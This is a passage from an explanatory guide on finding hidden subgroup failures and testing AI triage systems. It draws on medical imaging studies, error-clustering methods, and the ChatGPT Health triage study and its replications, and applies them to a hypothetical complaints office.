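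Complaints about agency staff are then a hidden subgroup, one that the system handles badly and that no label in the data marks. More rows for language, channel or length would not reveal it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* says that testers of software that analyses tissue slides can likewise check a subset only if the data identify the cases in it. Labels that do exist may be poor. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* compared groups of patients and found missing entries and impossible values, because the screening programme had not collected those details for that purpose.

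### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name, "hidden stratification", in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, and tried three ways of searching for hidden subgroups. Experts can list the subtypes they expect and label every test case, but this finds only subtypes they thought of. Reviewers can look for features that are more common among the system's errors than among its correct answers. This takes less labelling, but reviewers may overlook a pattern, especially in a rare group. An algorithm can also sort the cases into clusters and pick out those with high error rates, but this works only if the group's members resemble each other in the numbers the algorithm uses.

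The researchers applied these searches to three sets of X-rays and a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. The X-ray results were:

| X-rays | Task | Measure | Overall | Easiest subgroup | Hardest subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hips | Find fractures | Recall | 98% | Moderately displaced, 100% | Subtle, 90% |
| Limbs | Find anything abnormal | AUC | 0.91 | Metal implants, 0.98 | Degenerative joint disease, 0.76 |
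| Chests | Find collapsed lungs | AUC | 0.87 | With a chest drain, 0.94 | Without a drain, 0.77 |

A radiologist had labelled the subtypes for the hips and limbs. The gap for hips is based on only 38 subtle fractures, of which the software missed about four. The gap for limbs is large but probably harmless, since degenerative joint disease is rarely urgent.

The chest X-ray result is much more worrying, and a radiologist found it by looking through the software's errors. The data were 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions but not for chest drains, the tubes that treat a collapsed lung. The radiologist saw that many of the collapsed lungs the software had missed had no drain, and he then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not. Four-fifths had one, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.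 An untreated collapsed lung can kill. Even at a threshold where the software raised a false alarm on half of the X-rays without a collapsed lung, it missed 15% of the collapsed lungs without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one.

Clustering would also have suggested that the software did worse on collapsed lungs without drains. The researchers used k-means, which divides cases into a chosen number of clusters by assigning each case to the nearest cluster centre. Among the collapsed lungs, 84% of cases in a low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. But on the limb X-rays, k-means did not separate out degenerative joint disease, even though the software handled it badly.

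The photographs were grouped into 20 broad classes, such as marine mammals, each with five known subclasses. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 percentage points below that of its class. To check whether such differences were due to chance, the researchers shuffled the subclass labels at random. This reduced the variance in accuracy between subclasses by 66% on average, so most of the variance was not due to chance.

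Later papers often quote the finding that performance differs by "over 20%" between subgroups. This is a relative difference, and it is given inconsistently, as "over 20%" in the abstract and "up to 20%" in the introduction. For collapsed lungs, the AUC of 0.94 is 22% higher than the AUC of 0.77, but the absolute difference is 0.17.

### A detector that held up in every subgroup

A later detector did not have this weakness. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial product on 2,557 chest X-ray examinations labelled by three specialist radiologists. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and 0.997 for the more dangerous kind, in which trapped air pushes the heart to one side. The researchers checked both kinds in four subgroups: patients without a drain, without fractures, without air under the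 skin, and not upright. In all eight comparisons, the detector's AUC was no more than 0.05, the researchers' margin, below its overall AUC.

They credit the training labels, because the developers had trained the detector on 124 separate findings, with drains and collapsed lungs labelled separately. Patient position was the only one of the four features without a training label, and AUC fell most for patients who were not upright. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because collapsed lungs are also harder to see when a patient is lying down. The detector was also much better to begin with, so it may have depended less on drains.

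Some of the difference may come from how the detector was tested. The X-rays came from the same population as the training data, and only 39 of the more dangerous cases had no drain. The margin was also wide for such an accurate detector, because a fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the share of pairs it ranks in the wrong order. The lead author was at the company that makes the detector, though Oakden-Rayner was a co-author.

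Both studies can be right. Detailed labels probably protect against failures in the groups they describe. An office that trains its own classifier could label who was harmed and how, as well as whether the complaint was serious. But Seah and colleagues chose their four subgroups in advance, so their result is weak evidence about groups nobody has thought of.

### How Domino clusters errors

Unlike plain k-means, most later methods use the errors when forming clusters. One of the best known is Domino, a three-step method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) designed for images and medical signals.

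Domino first turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. It uses software that gives pictures and phrases comparable embeddings, so the embedding of a dog photograph is close to that of the words "a dog".

Next, it looks for groups whose members have similar embeddings and also similar errors. For each case and each possible group it calculates

fit = (group's share of all cases) × (closeness to the group's centre) × (share of the group with the same true label)^γ × (share of the group with the same prediction)^γ

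The algorithm measures how close a case is to a group's centre as a probability from a bell-shaped distribution around that centre. It starts with rough groups, works out how well each case fits each one, recalculates the groups from those fits, and repeats until the results barely change. The number γ sets how much the errors matter. If γ is zero, the algorithm groups complaints by content alone, and the letter about Dad's broken glasses joins other letters about lost property. If γ is very large, the algorithm puts all the misses together, whatever they are about. A value in between might produce a group of serious property complaints that the system did not escalate.

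Finally, Domino describes each group with a phrase. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

To test how well this works, the researchers built 1,235 settings in which they already knew the failing group, for example by making one kind of picture rare in training or by tying the right answer to a misleading feature. Domino identified the failing group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For ordinary photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the group's correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure.

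The best method of its time missed nearly two-thirds of the groups, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security. A much simpler approach beat Domino's clustering where the software relied on a misleading feature in photographs. It separates the misses from the false alarms, as a caseworker would do first.

There is less evidence for text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that researchers had tried these methods mainly on images and on a few simple language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Complaints may be harder to cluster because text embeddings tend to reflect the topic. Relatives' letters about falls, bills and medication could end up in many different clusters even though the system misses them for the same reason.

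### Describing errors in words

*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding combinations of words that distinguish a text classifier's errors from its correct answers. In the invented office, *my mother* together with *she says* might be such a combination. The method recovered patterns that the researchers already knew about, even when errors were rare and the vocabulary was large.

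Newer methods use a language model to describe the pattern in words. According to *CASPER* (2026), a system called LADDER retrieves sentences about features that contribute to errors and gives them to a language model, which proposes explanations. Its developers tested it only on images. *FLEx* (2026) works on text. It clusters a model's wrong answers with k-means and selects the one nearest the centre of each cluster to explain in words, keeping the next four in reserve in case the first is unclear. *CB-SLICE* (2026) covers models that predict simple concepts and then combine them into an answer. It groups errors by the concepts the model got wrong. A complaint system built this way might first predict who was harmed and whether anyone was injured, and its misses could then fall into groups such as "did not recognise an injury".

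These methods all assume that errors come in groups, and *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) partly supports this. It presents a way to learn simple text filters that catch a model's mistakes. For one small model writing a specialised kind of computer code, three of the 20 filters caught 52% of the errors, but about a quarter of the errors got past all 20. Some of an office's misses will probably also have nothing in common.

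A language model can write fifty fluent descriptions of a system's errors in a minute, and some will fit by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) therefore separates proposing hypotheses from testing them. One language model compares the answers of two AI systems and writes hypotheses about how they differ. Another uses each hypothesis to tell which system wrote answers that weren't used to generate it, with a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. An office could similarly ask one model what its missed complaints have in common, then test whether a second model can use that description to pick out missed complaints from another month.

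### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A cluster is useful only if someone can work out what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could do this, using 15 computer science students and software that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 pictures and, for each set, described a kind of picture they thought the software did badly on. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the software's errors. The researchers then found pictures matching each description and counted the description as correct if the software's accuracy on them was more than 20 points below its average.

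| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than the random errors, and even then about one description in four was wrong.

Students could not tell from a set of pictures whether their description was right. When a description matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of clustered pictures. Johnson and colleagues think the clustering methods cause this because they look for errors. If software recognises most pictures of broccoli on pizza but fails on 20 of them, a clustering method may show exactly those 20, and a viewer will wrongly conclude that pizza is the problem. The three students who saw the same cluster all gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

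The study was small, and complaint staff know their subject better than students know a random collection of photographs. But a caseworker who reads through missed cases is in much the same position as the students who saw random errors and were right about a third of the time.

### The best average model in a new setting

Hidden subgroups also matter when an office buys a system that did well elsewhere. In the MIT news article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis), the researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi warns that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

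The range comes from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For each dataset, the researchers trained hundreds or thousands of models on data from one setting, such as one group of hospitals, and tested them on data from another. Models that were more accurate in the first setting were usually more accurate over all the data from the second. The researchers then searched for the largest subset of the second setting's data in which this relationship reversed.

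| New data | Models trained | Largest subset with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches of objects | 2,804 | 6% |
| Wildlife photographs | 2,980 | 25% |
| Tissue slides, two hospitals | 944 | 25% and 40% |
| Photographs of objects | 4,200 | 30% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 710 | 50% |
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 75% |

Ghassemi's statement is stronger than these figures support. The researchers counted a subset as reversed if the correlation between the models' accuracy in the two settings was −0.3 or lower. At −0.3, models that do better in one setting tend only slightly to do worse in the other, and the best model in one may be far from the worst in the other. The chest X-rays are a more serious case, since the correlation was 0.86 over all the new images but −0.60 in the selected subset.

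The researchers chose the subsets to produce a reversal, so the result might only reflect that selection, but the reversals also appeared in models not used in the search, including models with a different design. Random subsets did not show a reversal, and neither did the images that most models got wrong, so the chosen subsets are not just hard cases. However, ready-made models with no special training on the first setting did not show reversals. The finding therefore applies most clearly to a classifier trained on another office's complaints, and less clearly to a general language model given instructions.

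The subsets' contents were also hard to identify. When the researchers had AI models describe them, one description of a subset of ordinary photographs was "x-ray or radiographic".

A complaints office that is choosing between two AI triage systems can run both on its own complaints and read those that only one of them escalates. The other system has missed any serious complaints among these. This takes far less work than reading every complaint, but it will not find the serious ones that both systems miss.

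### Misses written on someone else's behalf

A caseworker in the hypothetical office reads the 36 missed complaints and notices that in 24 of them the writer is complaining on behalf of someone else, usually their own parent. The office's table has no row for these complaints. It would have had one if the office had copied the field in Gillespie and Reader's coding form that records who complained.

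Relatives and friends wrote 24 of the 36 serious complaints that the system missed, but this alone doesn't show that it misses their complaints more often. If they also wrote two-thirds of the 164 serious complaints that it caught, its recall would be the same for their complaints as for the rest. The caseworker therefore has to read the caught complaints too, and finds that relatives and friends wrote only 66 of them. The system caught 66 of 90 serious complaints written for someone else (73%) and 98 of 110 written by the person affected (89%).

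A gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.6% of the time if the caseworker had set out to test this one difference. But the caseworker was looking for anything unusual, and could equally have noticed a gap by ward, day of the week or length of letter. Nobody knows how many features the caseworker considered, so the figure can't be corrected afterwards for multiple comparisons. The 16-point gap is also probably larger than the true difference, because a pattern is easier to notice in a month when chance has exaggerated it.

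In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured how much a second set of data helps to rule out false patterns. They randomly shuffled a language model's errors, so that any pattern would be false, and searched for patterns among 41 features. They found at least one in 23% of attempts. When they also required the pattern to reappear in separate data, in the same direction and with a gap of at least 10 points, this fell to 8.5%. With a standard statistical correction and the same second check, the rate was 1.4%.

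The office can test its suspicion in the same way:

1. It writes down what counts as "written for someone else" before anyone looks at new complaints. The rule has to cover awkward cases, such as a solicitor's letter or a daughter who was also hurt.
2. It decides what result would confirm the suspicion, for instance recall at least 10 points lower for these complaints, with a 95% interval for the gap that excludes zero.
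3. It takes complaints that played no part in suggesting the idea. These can come from next month, or from an earlier month that reviewers have already labelled but the caseworker has not read.
4. Reviewers find the serious complaints and mark who wrote each one, without knowing which the system escalated. Only then does the office compare recall.

The test requires reading many complaints. If the true gap is 16 points, one more month with 200 serious complaints gives about an 80% chance that the interval will exclude zero. If the gap is 10 points, the chance is a little under half, and the office would need about two and a half months of complaints to reach 80%. Repantis and colleagues had only 55 to 80 cases in each half of their data, and in simulations with real gaps of 5 to 15 points, their method confirmed the gap less than 10% of the time. Failing to confirm the gap in a small sample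 is therefore no reason to drop the idea.

Suppose that the office reads all of the next month's complaints and gets this:

| | Written for someone else | Written by the person affected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month that suggested the idea | 66 of 90 (73%) | 98 of 110 (89%) | 16 points |
| Fresh month | 71 of 92 (77%) | 96 of 108 (89%) | 12 points |

The gap in the fresh month is 12 points, with an interval of about 1 to 22. The interval excludes zero, so the suspicion passes the test. The office should quote 12 points as its estimate rather than 16, which comes from the month in which the gap was first noticed.

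One likely reason the system misses these complaints is that more of them are worded indirectly, though the result does not establish the cause. In the first month, 28 of the 90 complaints written for someone else were indirect, compared with 12 of the other 110. At the system's usual miss rates of 70% for indirect complaints and 5% for plain ones, that mix alone would produce about 23 misses among the 90, and there were 24. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* separated similarly overlapping factors in breast X-rays. After adjusting for race, age and breast density together, it still found more misses where the tissue was distorted, but no significant link between misses and race or density.

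The office would therefore do better to improve how the system handles indirect wording than to teach it about relatives. The new group is still useful, though, because a complaint form can ask people whether they are writing for someone else but can't ask whether they are being indirect. The office could then read more of the unescalated complaints from people who answer yes.

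## Testing with hard cases and reworded complaints

The office now suspects that the system misses relatives' complaints because many of them describe the harm indirectly. The office can't easily test this with real letters, because an indirect letter usually also differs from a plain one in length, subject and the harm it describes. If the office writes its own letters, it can keep the facts fixed and change only the wording.

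Staff write test cases at every level of severity, with extra cases at the extremes, and change one feature of a case at a time. They run each version several times and record how often the triage decision changes.

### One complaint in four versions

Suppose the office writes a complaint about a hospital giving a patient a drug overdose. This belongs on the office's list of complaints it must never miss, because poor care put the patient's life in danger.

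| Version | Text | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | *On Tuesday night a nurse gave my mother ten times her dose of morphine. She stopped breathing and a doctor had to revive her.* | Escalate |
| Calm | *I would be grateful if you could look into my mother's care on Tuesday night. I understand that a nurse gave her ten times her dose of morphine, and that a doctor had to revive her when she stopped breathing.* | Escalate |
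| Buried in a long letter | Two pages about parking charges, cold meals and a lost cardigan, with this in the middle: *We were late back to the car on Tuesday night because a nurse had given my mother ten times her dose of morphine, and a doctor had to revive her when she stopped breathing.* | Escalate |
| Playing down the harm | *I don't want to make a fuss, and I'm sure it was an honest mistake, but on Tuesday night a nurse gave my mother ten times her dose of morphine. She stopped breathing and a doctor had to revive her.* | Escalate |
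| Control | The same long letter without the sentence about morphine | Do not escalate |

All four versions should get the same result because the facts are the same. Without the control, a system that escalates every long letter would pass.

Small mistakes in wording can spoil the comparison. If the last of the four versions said *she's fine now*, it would add a fact about the patient, so a different decision might be reasonable. The long letter changes both the length and the opening subject. To separate their effects, the office could write another letter that is just as long but opens with the overdose.

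Someone should therefore check the versions before testing the system on them. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 60 medical cases and told it not to add or remove facts. A physician compared each reworded case with its original and judged that eight had changed the urgency or the content, including four that had softened the signs of urgency. An office can ask caseworkers to judge each version without seeing the others, and rewrite any that they would not escalate.

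The safest way to reword a complaint is to add a single phrase. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* used this method to vary details such as the patient's language and insurance. But a label added at the end of a letter doesn't reproduce the way people play down an injury, so testing the effect of tone requires rewriting the letter itself.

### Repeated runs and ordinary paraphrases

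A classifier based on word counts gives the same text the same score every time. A language model may not, and a tester who runs each version once can mistake this variation for an effect of the wording. If a system escalates a borderline letter 80% of the time, two runs of the identical letter will disagree with probability

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

Suppose the office runs each version 20 times and gets these results:

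| Version | Escalated, out of 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Plain | 20 |
| Calm | 19 |
| Buried in a long letter | 7 |
| Playing down the harm | 15 |
| Control | 0 |

The one miss on the calm version means little. A gap as large as the one between 20 and 15 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the office should run those two versions again. The result for the long letter is far too low to be chance. But all 100 runs concern one overdose, so the office should try the same four versions with perhaps ten other incidents before concluding that the system overlooks harm buried in long letters.

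A system can also be consistently wrong. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* ran 40 emergency cases 20 times each through two triage tools. One tool combined a language model with fixed rules and always gave a case the same urgency level. The other had no such rules, and on average 85% of its runs on a case gave the same level. Yet in the paper's larger analysis of emergency visits, the more consistent tool under-triaged 30% of patients, compared with 13% for the other.

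Asking the system how confident it is doesn't replace repeated runs. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 answers that rated an emergency too low.

Even a harmless rewording may change some decisions. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore argues that testers should compare the change they care about with an ordinary paraphrase that alters about as much of the text. Otherwise, a change to 3% of the words will look harmless beside a paraphrase that alters 20% of them, even if the smaller change has a real effect.

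This comparison weakens some of the evidence from the MIT group's follow-up study, in which changes of gender and tone affected language models more than medical students. *Compared to What?* reanalysed those data against paraphrases and found that changing the patient's gender had no detectable effect beyond that of rewording. Only colourful language still had a significant effect, and only on the smaller model. A system that changes its decision after any paraphrase is still unreliable for the complaints office, but it needs a different remedy from one that reacts to a particular tone.

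### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool from OpenAI, between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. According to the study log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini, which is far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two forms, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests, which gave 60 written cases, or vignettes. They made 16 versions of each vignette, using every combination of four details: whether the patient was Black or White, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. The tool answered each version once, in a new conversation,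 giving 960 responses.

Three physicians had independently chosen the right level of care for each vignette, with very high agreement. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer, and the tool did as follows on those:

| Right advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
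| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The tool did worst at the two ends of the scale, but not all systems do. The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test correctly classified 94% of emergencies but only 20% of cases that needed an assessment within a week. Testers should include extreme cases because misses there do the most harm, but they should not assume that performance is worst there.

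The 52% in the bottom row is 33 of 64 responses. In all 33, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The emergencies were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the misses were very uneven:

| Emergency | Missed, with measurements | Missed, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

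The tool often identified the danger in its explanation. It described the diabetic patient as probably having early or mild ketoacidosis, which is always an emergency, and still recommended waiting. For the asthma patient, it cited the ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign.

The researchers added four textbook emergencies after a reviewer worried that the study had too few: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. It seems to have recognised emergencies with classic signs and missed those in which the patient was getting worse but did not yet look desperately ill. However, OpenAI may have changed the model by the time the researchers ran these cases on 27 January.

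A complaints office should also write serious test cases in which the harm is still developing. A system that escalates *the night nurse hit my father* may miss *Mum has lost two stone since Easter and they keep telling us she isn't hungry*.

### The effect of playing down symptoms

ChatGPT Health was more likely to change its advice when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, its advice differed from its answer to the unaltered vignette in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with such a remark and 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6).

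In the raw figures, the advice was four times as likely to change, although the reported odds ratio is 11.7. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the raw figures give an odds ratio of (32/208) / (8/232), or about 4.5. The 11.7 comes from a model that compares versions of the same vignette, which usually gives a larger ratio when the advice changes much more easily for some vignettes than for others.

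The result is also weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. According to the abstract, most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but Ramaswamy and colleagues put the count at 21 of 40 in their reply to the reviewers. Eight of those 40 changes occurred when nobody had played anything down. These vignettes had two acceptable levels of urgency, so most of the changes were not errors. In the vignettes that had one right answer and required care within 48 hours or sooner, the tool under-triaged 13.4% of the time with the remark and 17.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

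The study therefore shows that such remarks can move advice on borderline cases. It does not show that they make the tool miss emergencies.

Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect. The tool under-triaged 17.0% of responses about Black patients and 14.3% about White patients, and the figures for women and men happened to be the same. The odds ratio for race was 1.96, but its confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the study can't rule out a large disadvantage for Black patients. The prompts mentioned race only when the patient was Black.

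The study also shows that a single case can suggest the wrong explanation for a failure. ChatGPT Health sometimes displays a banner with details of a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, which suggested that normal results suppressed it. The researchers then wrote more scenarios, and in one of these the banner appeared in all 16 versions with results and in only 7 of the 16 without. The failure was widespread, as 10 of the 14 vignettes, covering seven scenarios with and without results, never produced a banner.

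### Sixty-four responses from four vignettes

The 64 responses cover 16 versions each of four vignettes, which describe only two conditions. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 40% to 63% for the miss rate (33 of 64), but that interval would be right only if the responses were to 64 separate emergencies.

Versions of the same vignette tend to get the same answer, so each additional version adds little information about emergencies in general. A standard formula estimates how many independent responses the data are worth:

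effective number = number of responses / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of versions per vignette and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same vignette. If ρ is 0, the versions are independent, and if it is 1, they are copies. The miss rates of 81%, 94%, 31% and 0% imply a ρ of about 0.75, so

effective number = 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.75) ≈ 5

The 64 responses therefore carry about as much information as five independent ones. This estimate is rough because it depends on only four vignettes. Treating each vignette's miss rate as a single observation gives an interval from 0% to 100%.

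The choice of vignettes matters just as much. Adding the textbook emergencies to the original ones gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies, because the cases were not a random sample of the emergencies that people bring to it.

The psychiatric study handled repetition better. It found 23 misses in 415 responses, which came from 15 chatbots answering 28 emergency vignettes. Treating the responses as independent would give an interval of 3.7% to 8.2% for the miss rate. The published interval, which allows for the repetition, is 1.8% to 15.9%.

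Running many versions of one case is still useful because it shows which details change the system's answer. Sixteen versions of an asthma attack are a reasonable way to study the effect of a relative's remark. To estimate a miss rate, the researchers would have needed many more different emergencies, even if they ran only one version of each.

### Objections from the reviewers and OpenAI

In the peer reviews, which the journal published, one reviewer wrote that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what patients type, and that people in real emergencies are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Another objected that the prompt forced the tool to choose one of four letters, and suggested letting it answer freely. The same reviewer pointed out that the headline figure came from only two conditions, and that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if most of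 the variations make no difference.

Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted the last objection and also warned that the failure might not extend to other emergencies. They kept the forced-letter format because it makes scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that they had tried no other prompts. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, since real patients give less complete and less orderly accounts. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

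OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower, quoted by Healthcare Brew (2026), called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that people are meant to use the tool in a conversation where they answer follow-up questions.

A conversation can supply missing facts, but there is little evidence that it reliably does. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes an Oxford study in which people discussed invented medical scenarios with chatbots. Only 43% then made the right decision about what to do next. One participant mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had" and was advised to go to the emergency room. Another described the same life-threatening scenario without that phrase and was advised to take aspirin and stay home. OpenAI replied that the study used an older version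 of ChatGPT.

The objection about follow-up questions matters less for complaint triage. A complaint usually arrives as one finished letter, and the software has to sort it without asking anything. The objection to forcing a lettered answer is more serious for an office, because triage systems often have to choose a level from a list.

### When the answer format changes the result

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) later gave the same 60 vignettes to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, according to the psychiatric study, and all the misses were on vignettes without measurements.

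Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined the format of the test. They used general-purpose models because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia. In an earlier version of their paper, they concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance. In the current version, they withdraw that conclusion and add a larger experiment whose results suggest the opposite.

The earlier experiment used 17 new scenarios. For an asthma attack, the researchers kept the medical content the same and asked each model either to choose a letter or to answer in its own words. These are the numbers of answers that recommended emergency care:

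| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Accuracy rose to 100% for three of the models, from between 0% and 24%. Anyone who had tested those three only with letters would have concluded that they can't recognise this emergency.

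The newer experiment used the original 60 vignettes, without remarks from relatives or barriers to care, and six models. The researchers changed the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately:

| Message | Answer | Correct, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact original prompt | Letter, explanation and confidence | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, answer instructions removed | Free text | 81% | 35% |
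| Natural wording | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Natural wording | One letter only | 84% | 21% |

The free-text format did worst here, and requiring a letter answer removed most of the apparent misses. Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points across the four formats, while emergency under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%.

The experiments disagree partly because they used different cases. The asthma attack that every model recognised in free text was a new scenario. On the original asthma vignette without measurements, only one of the 18 free-text answers counted as recommending emergency care. The main comparison in the earlier experiment also changed several things at once, including the general instructions to the model and, in some messages, how much information the patient gave.

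Scoring explains much of the rest. A letter answer already corresponds to one of the four levels, but a free-text answer has to be converted into one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models for this, instructing them to score the main recommendation and ignore any advice about what to do if things changed. For the diabetic patient without test results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. The scale has no level for same-day care, and one scoring model counted 3 of the 12 answers as emergency advice while the other counted 6.

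Every free-text answer that counted as a missed emergency received the level "within 24–48 hours". The advice above will get a patient help much sooner than advice to wait two days, but both get the same score. The physician who reviewed a small sample of the answers considered most of them safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency department, which the original study had treated as the only right answer. The original label is better supported for the version with measurements, which included raised carbon dioxide, a sign that the patient may soon be unable to breathe adequately.

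The replication doesn't show that format accounts for the ChatGPT Health result. The models generated new answers for each format, so their advice may have changed as well as their scores, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two. The 17% is also not directly comparable with the original 52%, because it comes from other models and leaves out most of the 16 versions. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergency vignettes when tested on the matching version of each. The replication's emergency figures have the same weakness as the original's, since they rest on the same four vignettes. With the exact prompt, all eight misses came from the asthma case without measurements.

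Format mattered less in the psychiatric study. The chatbots recognised 94% of emergencies when they chose from its four levels and 96% when they gave one sentence of free-text advice.

A complaints office should therefore test the system in the exact form it will use. If the software assigns a level, the office should score that level. If it writes a summary for a caseworker, the test should cover what caseworkers decide after reading it. Before seeing any results, the office should also decide how to score conditional answers, such as *escalate if nobody can explain the bruise*. That answer counts as a miss if no one will go and ask about the bruise.

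Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried a longer prompt that asked the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention. GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on the vignettes was 87% with the simple request for a letter and 90% with the longer prompt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82% to 67%. Each figure for the longer prompt comes from a single run, but a 15-point drop is a good reason to repeat the hard cases after any change to the instructions.

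### From a failed test to a number of misses

A hard-case test can show that a failure exists and, if the versions differ in only one way, what triggers it. The number of people affected also depends on how many real complaints share that feature, which the test can't measure. In the invented test, the system missed the overdose in 13 of 20 runs, or 65%, when the writer buried it in a long letter. If 5 of the month's 200 serious complaints are like that letter, the office can expect about 3 misses from this cause; if 30 are, it can expect about 20. The office would have to read real complaints to find out which estimate is closer, and the 65% may not hold for other letters.

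Test results are easily mistaken for rates in everyday use, as in news reports on the ChatGPT Health study. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reported that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases it received. Among responses to cases with a single right answer, the rate was actually 9% overall and 52% for emergencies. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT under-triages the millions of people who ask it about their health, few of whom have an emergency such as an asthma attack.

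An office can act on a clear failure without knowing how often such cases occur. ChatGPT Health recommended waiting a day or two in 13 of 16 responses about a patient whose measurements pointed to failing lungs, which was worth fixing even if such patients rarely consult it. After a fix, the testers need new cases, because a developer can get the system to pass the morphine letter test just by adding a line about overdoses to its instructions. The system may still miss a fall or an assault mentioned in the middle of another long letter.

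## Choosing when to escalate: thresholds, costs and human review

Suppose the system ranks the long letter about the morphine overdose 600th of the month's 10,000 complaints. The office escalates only the top 458, so it misses the letter, but a slightly lower threshold would catch it. If the system instead ranked the letter 7,000th, the office would have to read 7,000 complaints to reach it. Either failure counts as one miss in a test report, so the office can tell them apart only by checking where each missed complaint ranked.

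Of the office's 36 misses, 20 are among the 1,000 complaints just below the threshold and 16 are further down.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose that a complaint has probability *p* of being serious. If the office escalates it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If the office does not, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Escalating is cheaper when

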